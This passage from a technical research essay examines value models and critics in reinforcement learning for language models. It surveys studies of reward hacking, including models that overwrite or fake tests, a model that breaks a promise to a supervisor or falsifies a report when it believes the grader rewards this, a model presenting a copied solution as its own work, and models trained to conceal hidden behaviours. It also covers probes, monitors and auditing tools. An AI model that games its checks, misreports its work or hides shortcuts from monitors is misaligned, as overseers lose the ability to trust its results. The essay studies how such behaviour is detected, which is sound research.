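*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the decline expected from this argument. In one comparison, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 percent ahead of repeated sampling at a sample size of 1, but about 5 percent behind at 32. Search guided by a value model also fell behind, and the problem was worse on harder questions. Wang and colleagues' search, however, kept improving up to much larger budgets. It drops only half of the partial answers in each round,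 which limits the damage from a single bad estimate, and its final vote needs several answers to agree.

Search also changes the text that the value model has to judge. Bhandari and colleagues give a condition under which choosing actions can't make an agent worse on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\,\sim\,\text{search}}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \ge 0.$$

Here $A^{\pi}$ is the true advantage of an action for the agent without search, but the average is over the situations that the agent reaches *with* search. A value model that is accurate on attempts without search may still be inaccurate in those situations. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues used the critic alone to choose tokens, the text became much less fluent, so the critic was probably scoring text unlike any it had trained on.

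The same difficulty arises when the policy changes. Wang and colleagues used the value model for their 1.5B policy to guide larger ones. Guided search beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7B policy but by only 1.4 with a 14B policy. On the 2025 AIME, the guided 14B policy scored 59.6 percent, below the 67.0 percent for majority voting. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the value model's training data.

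Even on familiar text, the estimates may be too coarse to choose between similar continuations. With independent errors of 0.2, a value model picks the better of two continuations 99 percent of the time if their true values differ by 0.65, but only 57 percent of the time if they differ by 0.05. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), on critics for long agent tasks, therefore treats ranking alternative actions as a separate problem from predicting reward accurately overall. Coarse estimates may also explain why Wang and colleagues got their best results with blocks of 4,096 tokens. Two long blocks can differ more in value than two sentences can, and a search that uses long blocks makes fewer choices that could be wrong.

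### Finding the step where an answer went wrong

To diagnose errors in an answer, a researcher can estimate the value after each step and see how it changes. Suppose a policy writes the following five steps of a longer solution. In step 3 it finds a substitution that simplifies the equation. In step 4 it drops a minus sign, and in step 5 it does correct algebra on the wrong expression.

The number of continuations needed to confirm a change from $V_1$ to $V_2$ follows from the standard error of resampled values. If the change is to be $z$ times its standard error, each of the two points needs

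$$K = \frac{z^2\left[V_1(1-V_1) + V_2(1-V_2)\right]}{(V_2 - V_1)^2}.$$

The table uses a minimum of $z = 2$, at which a real change has only a 50 percent chance of measuring more than two standard errors. At $z = 3$, the chance is about 84 percent.

| Step | Value after it | Change | Continuations per point, $z = 2$ | Continuations per point, $z = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
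| 2 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 780 | 1,755 |
| 3 | 0.85 | +0.40 | 10 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | – | – |

The formula underestimates how many continuations are needed when the sample is very small, so ten are a safer minimum even for step 4. About 22 continuations at each point are enough to identify both the decisive step and the mistake. The small rise at step 2 isn't worth the sampling needed to confirm it. No sample can prove that the change at step 5 is exactly zero, but 512 continuations at each point would estimate it to within 0.05. Judging step 1 would require the value of the prompt.

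A sharp fall in estimated value shows where the policy's chances of success dropped. The error is often at that step but not always, so someone still has to read it. The policy might have chosen a valid method that it can't carry out. Or it might have made an earlier mistake that it would usually have caught, in which case the sharp fall comes only when a later step builds on the mistake. If the policy had almost no chance from the start, the value can't fall sharply, however many errors the answer contains.

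An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard this can be to judge from a single estimate. The question involves moving the first digit of a four-digit number outside a square root. The policy misread this as moving the digit to the end of the number, but the value model still gave the block 0.337, compared with 0.999 for a block based on the correct reading. Wang and colleagues take the score as a sign that serious mistakes are hard to detect in otherwise coherent reasoning. But 0.337 would also be accurate if the policy noticed the misreading about a third of the time. Sampling about 20 continuations from the end of the block would help distinguish these explanations.

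Long answers need more caution. In an answer with 200 steps, about nine changes would exceed two standard errors by chance even if no step had any effect. The largest measured changes are also likely to be exaggerated, for the same reason that search picks overestimates. A researcher can use a few continuations per step to find candidate steps, then retest those steps with new continuations. Zhang also recommends first measuring a noise floor by repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ.

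If the value is high early on and low near the end, repeatedly halving the range of steps takes far fewer estimates. The researcher estimates the value in the middle, keeps the half that begins high and ends low, and repeats. Eight estimates are enough to find a fall among 200 steps, though not necessarily the largest one.

A fitted value model could also help narrow down where to look, with resampling used only in doubtful places. *FOCUS* (2026) similarly trains critics for agents by sampling continuations where they should reduce the critic's error most. With the same amount of generation per step, its policies outperformed those trained with GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, search and code tasks.

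### Detecting answers that exploit a faulty checker

A policy can have a high value because it solves the problem or because it exploits the checker. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by measuring how much of its reasoning the policy needs to pass the checker.

TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the policy answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and records the share that pass the faulty checker. The score is the area under the curve of these pass rates. A policy that needs its reasoning to reach the answer might have pass rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after each fifth of the reasoning, which average 0.36. A policy that copies a leaked answer might have rates of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.96. TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the average score for the model before reinforcement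 learning.

Unlike resampling, this doesn't let the policy continue its reasoning. Resampling would give a high value from the start both for a cheating policy and for an honest one that can easily solve the problem.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models with RLOO on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. The models often wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the loophole. The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cheating or raises false alarms. With leaked answers and a 3B model, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6, compared with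 less than 0.1 for the larger model.

TRACE could also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided answers into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked problem numbers.

The loopholes were simple and artificial, and exploiting a real one may take as much reasoning as solving the task. A policy that doesn't cheat but keeps writing long after it has found the answer would also get a high score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that training against the score would teach a policy to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning.

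If a stricter checker is available, such as a larger set of hidden tests, the researcher can score the same resampled continuations with both checkers, without generating more. If 90 percent of continuations after some step pass the original tests but only 30 percent pass the stricter ones, most of the value at that point comes from the original checker's weakness. The policy probably took the shortcut at a step where the first pass rate jumps and the second doesn't.

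## Testing whether a value estimate says anything about the goal

Scoring the same continuations with two checkers shows how much of a high value comes from a checker's weakness, but not whether the policy is aiming at that weakness. An investigator has to make several assumptions to get from "the estimated value is high here" to "the model pursues this", and each can fail on its own.

### From a high value to a goal

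Spelled out, the inference consists of five statements:

1. A value readout is high at some point in an answer.
2. The policy would in fact earn a high reward from that point.
3. The policy's activations contain this forecast.
4. The policy chooses its tokens because of the forecast.
5. It would do the same in situations unlike its training.

Resampling can confirm statement 2, and a well-controlled probe supports statement 3. Only statements 4 and 5 are about goals, and a value estimate doesn't test them, however accurate it is.

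The test is difficult partly because the investigator chooses the reward. Fitting or resampling values requires a rule for scoring the continuations. If the rule gives 1 to any answer containing "therefore", most maths prompts might have a value of 0.97. That estimate would be correct, but nobody would conclude from it that the policy is trying to write "therefore". A high value shows only that the policy tends to produce what the rule rewards, and an investigator who doesn't yet suspect a particular goal doesn't know which rule to use.

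A critic is trained to predict a reward that the developers already know. They could learn something new about goals from the critic only where its output departs from that reward, and the policy may depart from the reward in a different way. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, where the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level during training. They averaged the critic's output over 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Someone relying on the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

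The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, although the critic's output was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall. Both fitted the training levels perfectly without depending on the coin.

### A faulty checker and three policies that pass it

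Suppose each prompt in a coding set contains three worked examples, and the checker runs only those three. A program that stores the three expected outputs passes without doing the task. Suppose also that 90 percent of a policy's answers to these prompts pass the checker and 20 percent do the task. If every program that does the task also passes, 70 percent of the answers pass without doing it and 10 percent fail.

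An accurate critic trained on this checker's rewards outputs 0.9 on average for such prompts. At least three kinds of policy fit that forecast:

- One aims at the checker. It works out what the checker compares and writes whatever will pass.
- One has a habit. Stored outputs earned reward in training, so it now writes them whenever a prompt contains examples, without representing the checker at all.
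- One aims to help the user but misreads the prompt, taking the three examples for the whole specification.

If all three give the same probability to every possible answer $y$, then the value of any prefix $s$,

$$V(s) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\,R(y),$$

is the same for all three as well. A better critic or more samples would estimate this number more precisely without separating the policies. Scoring the answers by whether they do the task doesn't help either, since it gives 0.2 in all three cases.

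The policies would behave differently in other settings. The policy that aims at the checker might edit the tests if it had write access to them. The habit would do no harm on prompts without examples. Adding a sentence that says the examples are incomplete would probably correct the misreading.

### Changing what the checker rewards

Changing the checker can't show whether a frozen policy follows it when the policy has no information about the change. If the developer silently adds hidden inputs that catch stored outputs, the pass rate drops from 90 to 20 percent for all three policies, but the policies themselves stay the same.

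Training on the new checker doesn't separate them either, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely whatever produced them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows how closely behaviour can follow the available reward. Wu and Tang used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on coding problems and let them overwrite the test function. At first the models rewrote the tests but failed their own versions. They then went back to solving the problems, and after about 25 steps returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned more, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama still did. We would expect this behaviour both from a policy that seeks reward and from one that simply repeats what has worked.

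The investigator therefore has to tell the model about the change and leave its weights alone. But the content of the message matters. If the prompt says that the checker now runs hidden inputs, the policy that aims at the checker should try to solve the task properly, and so should the one that had misread the prompt. To separate them, the message has to set the checker against the user. Suppose two coding styles, X and Y, are equally good, and the investigator tells the model that the checker rewards one while the user wants the other. These made-up figures show how often each policy would write X:

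| Policy | Checker rewards X, user wants Y | Checker rewards Y, user wants X | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aims at the checker | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows a habit | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Aims to help the user | 10% | 90% | −80 points |

A difference of zero is the hardest result to interpret, because it also arises if the model ignores or disbelieves the message.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

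A capable model may recognize such a message as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model sides with the user because it expects graders to reward that. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning.

For each claim, such as "the grader rewards list comprehensions", a language model wrote about 4,600 documents in the style of memos, news articles and papers. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. A matching set says that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. One copy of the model trains on these documents, and another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the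 model shows feature $f$ when the grader $G$ rewards it and the other authority $D$ opposes it, the measurement is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

This is the last column of the table above. An earlier version with only one authority failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would agree, and adopted them.

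To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right authority for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers suspect this version learned its preference poorly, since the original model already favoured the grader.

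They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion.

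| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers obtained this direct evidence for statement 4 without any value estimate. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. In tests of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training while gaps between pairs of other authorities changed little, so the change wasn't a general increase in deference to authority.

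Another result helps distinguish a habit from a goal. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's supposed preference for comprehensions or loops shifted the cheating model's choice between them by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A habit of editing tests would not explain the larger shift. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to only 15.

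Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before they worked, so a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents were poor. The o3 result comes from one training run, and all the measurements are on fine-tuned copies of the models. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

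### Intervening on the supposed value signal

If a policy chooses tokens because of a forecast of reward, changing the forecast should change its choices. Changing a separate critic's output can't affect those choices, because the policy doesn't use the critic when it generates text. A test therefore has to change the policy's own activations and measure whether its choices change. Zeroing the value neurons that Xu and colleagues identified made a model much worse at mathematics, but this result measures the model's ability rather than its choices.

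The faulty checker allows a better test. The investigator lets the policy start writing stored outputs, then slightly lowers the supposed value signal and counts how often the policy switches to a real solution. The policy should switch more often if its choice depends on that signal, and continue if writing stored outputs is just a habit. The test still needs the usual control, an equal change to an unrelated direction. The signal must also be specific to the checker's reward, because lowering a general confidence signal might make even a policy that is writing a real solution start again.

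Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used an intervention that is gentler than zeroing. They studied Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. Of 103 long agent transcripts, 42 ended in a successful cheat. Another language model labelled the sentences in which the agent decided to cheat or explicitly declined to. From the average activations in both kinds of sentence, the researchers computed a direction $u$ that points from declining towards cheating. While the model reasons, the intervention replaces each activation $h$ with

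$$h - \max(0,\ u \cdot h - \tau)\,u.$$

This changes the activation only if it extends past a threshold $\tau$ along $u$. Meek and colleagues report that such interventions significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability, and that directions found in coding tasks also reduced cheating in other tasks.

This shows that the policy's choices depend on the direction, but the direction isn't a forecast of reward. The researchers defined it by the difference between cheating and declining, and it translates into words such as "trick" and "disguised". A policy that cheats from habit could have such a direction too. To find out why the policy cheats, they would have to vary whether it expects cheating to be rewarded.

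Anthropic came closer to testing this with its model Claude Fable 5. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, steering against the model's representation of a grader, rather than of cheating, changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But an honest model may also use its representation of the grader to work out what a vague task requires, so some loss of reward doesn't prove that the model prioritizes the grader over the user.

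### Searching for hidden behaviour without a critic

These experiments begin with a suspicion about what the model might be pursuing, which auditors often don't have. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer, and the model began to behave in line with those preferences. They also introduced a way to question such a model by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal what the model has learned to hide as an assistant.

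In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared this technique with others on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

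| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The model's replies begun for it, from many generated openings | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the model, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Raw text continued by the model, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Tools that used activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigating agent did not use.

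AuditBench can't show how well a critic would have done by comparison, because its models learned their behaviours by imitation or from documents, with no reward for a critic to predict. It does show that auditors can often find a hidden behaviour with prompts alone. Explaining the behaviour is harder than finding it, since an auditor who discovers flattery still doesn't know whether the model aims to please or just habitually phrases things that way.

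### Internal signs of reward hacking

Wu and Tang looked for signs of cheating inside models during GRPO training, which doesn't use a critic. They wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and used the other 20 to check it. The models' average score along this direction rose with the rate of cheating when they could overwrite the tests, and stayed level when they couldn't. The score separated cheating answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

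Notably, a direction derived from everyday sentences worked on code. But a cheating answer in this experiment contains a rewritten test function, which a simple text search would also find, so the activations may only reflect what the model has just written. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent cheating mainly as opportunism rather than deliberate strategy, but their evidence shows only that one of the three concepts they tried tracked cheating better than the other two, deception and awareness of evaluation.

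Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that gives each token a probability of reward hacking. They fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They trained the monitor using only the models fine-tuned on one kind of data. On the models fine-tuned on mixtures, its decisions agreed with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95.

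F1 is difficult to judge without knowing how common hacking was. If 80 percent of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89. The monitor also learned to tell which version of the model was writing, which may involve differences in style unrelated to hacking. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. Since these models learned to hack from examples, the results may not carry over to hacking that arises from reinforcement learning.

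### What disappears with the critic, and what can replace it

A developer who trains without a critic loses four things besides the critic's use in training. The table compares them with the available substitutes.

| Lost | Substitute | Cost | What the substitute doesn't restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A forecast at each step | Resampling or a fitted value model | 20 continuations from each of ten points add about 100 answers' worth of text per answer | Resampled values for agents whose environment nobody saved |
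| A record across training | Saved answers, rewards and policy checkpoints | About 4 GB for a billion tokens of text, and 16 GB per checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter policy | Anything for outsiders who receive only the final model |
| The effect of the critic's loss on shared layers | A value head trained beside the policy | Little memory, but possible harm to the policy | The original effect, in a finished model |
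| A cheap monitor | Probes on the policy's activations | Labelled examples, then almost nothing per token | A forecast of reward, if the labels concern something else |

Resampling restores the forecast accurately for a single answer but takes too much compute for routine use on long answers. Once fitted, a value model needs little compute, but like a critic, it distinguishes between prompts far better than between steps within an answer.

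A GRPO run already records how often the policy solved each prompt when it was sampled. If developers keep the text, they can also recover forecasts within answers. With λ = 1, a critic learns only from prefixes and final rewards, so they can train one after the run on the saved answers in their original order. This also works for agents, because the critic needs only the saved transcripts and outcomes, not a restored environment. Developers would then do the computation they skipped during training, but only for runs they want to investigate.

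A critic trained afterwards can't show how critic errors shaped the policy, but a run without a critic has no such errors. The investigator should instead look at the advantages the policy received, which can be computed from the saved rewards and the training code.

**The shared layers.** When the critic is a value head on the policy network, the layers they share receive two gradients. For the parameters $\phi$ of those layers, the direction of the update is

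$$-\nabla_\phi L_{\text{policy}} - c\,\nabla_\phi (V - R)^2,$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the critic's loss. The second term pushes the policy's own activations to contain information about value, which might make later probes more accurate. If the critic is a separate network, as in InstructGPT and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the term is zero and leaving out the critic loses nothing here.

A developer could restore the term by adding a value head to a GRPO run without using its output for advantages. The extra objective might compete with the main one, as happened when Sareen and colleagues gave too much weight to teaching a policy to grade its own answers. To measure the benefit, the developer would have to train the same model with and without the extra loss, using several random seeds, and compare probes on the resulting models.

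A linear probe on 5,000 activations takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 16 billion, so probes add little enough computation to run on everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of evaluation. These probes ran on every reinforcement learning transcript during most of the later stages of training. Another model grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones.

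Such probes are better suited to detecting cheating than a critic, which predicts a high reward for both a successful cheat and an honest solution. Anthropic found some cases by accident, as when a probe for boredom flagged a coding agent that had copied the reference solution from the project's history and presented it as ordinary work. Anthropic also translated activations into short descriptions, one of which referred to making the choice look like good engineering practice. The company warns that these descriptions can be made up and doesn't treat them as reliable accounts of what the model is thinking.

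A monitor can stop being useful if training uses it as a target. Wu and Tang subtract their shortcut score from the reward and report less cheating than when they suppressed the direction only during generation. But subtracting the score also rewards cheating that the direction fails to detect. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found with its probes, but never used the probes' scores as a training signal.

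### How much the loss matters

The best argument for having a critic is that it could reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. Probes require labels, resampling requires a starting point, and experiments on beliefs require a suspected goal. A critic requires none of these because it learns from the training reward. Suppose an agent opens the file that contains its tests and the critic's output jumps from 0.3 to 0.9. Someone watching the run could notice this before the agent edited anything, and before anyone had thought to build a probe for it. Developers could train a critic afterwards from saved transcripts, but they would have to suspect a problem first, and outsiders with only the finished model couldn't do it.

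This argument requires a critic whose value estimate changes sharply after a single event. The critics that researchers have checked against resampled values mostly did not react this way, at least in mathematics, though opening a test file is much more conspicuous than dropping a minus sign. A jump in the estimate would also be ambiguous, because opening the tests is a normal part of honest programming and can raise an honest agent's chance of success.

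The opposing argument is that even a perfectly accurate critic couldn't distinguish a policy that aims to satisfy the checker from one that passes it by habit. The critic might help researchers choose which situations to test, but they would still need an experiment like the one on o3's promises, which tested how changing the model's beliefs affected its behavior.
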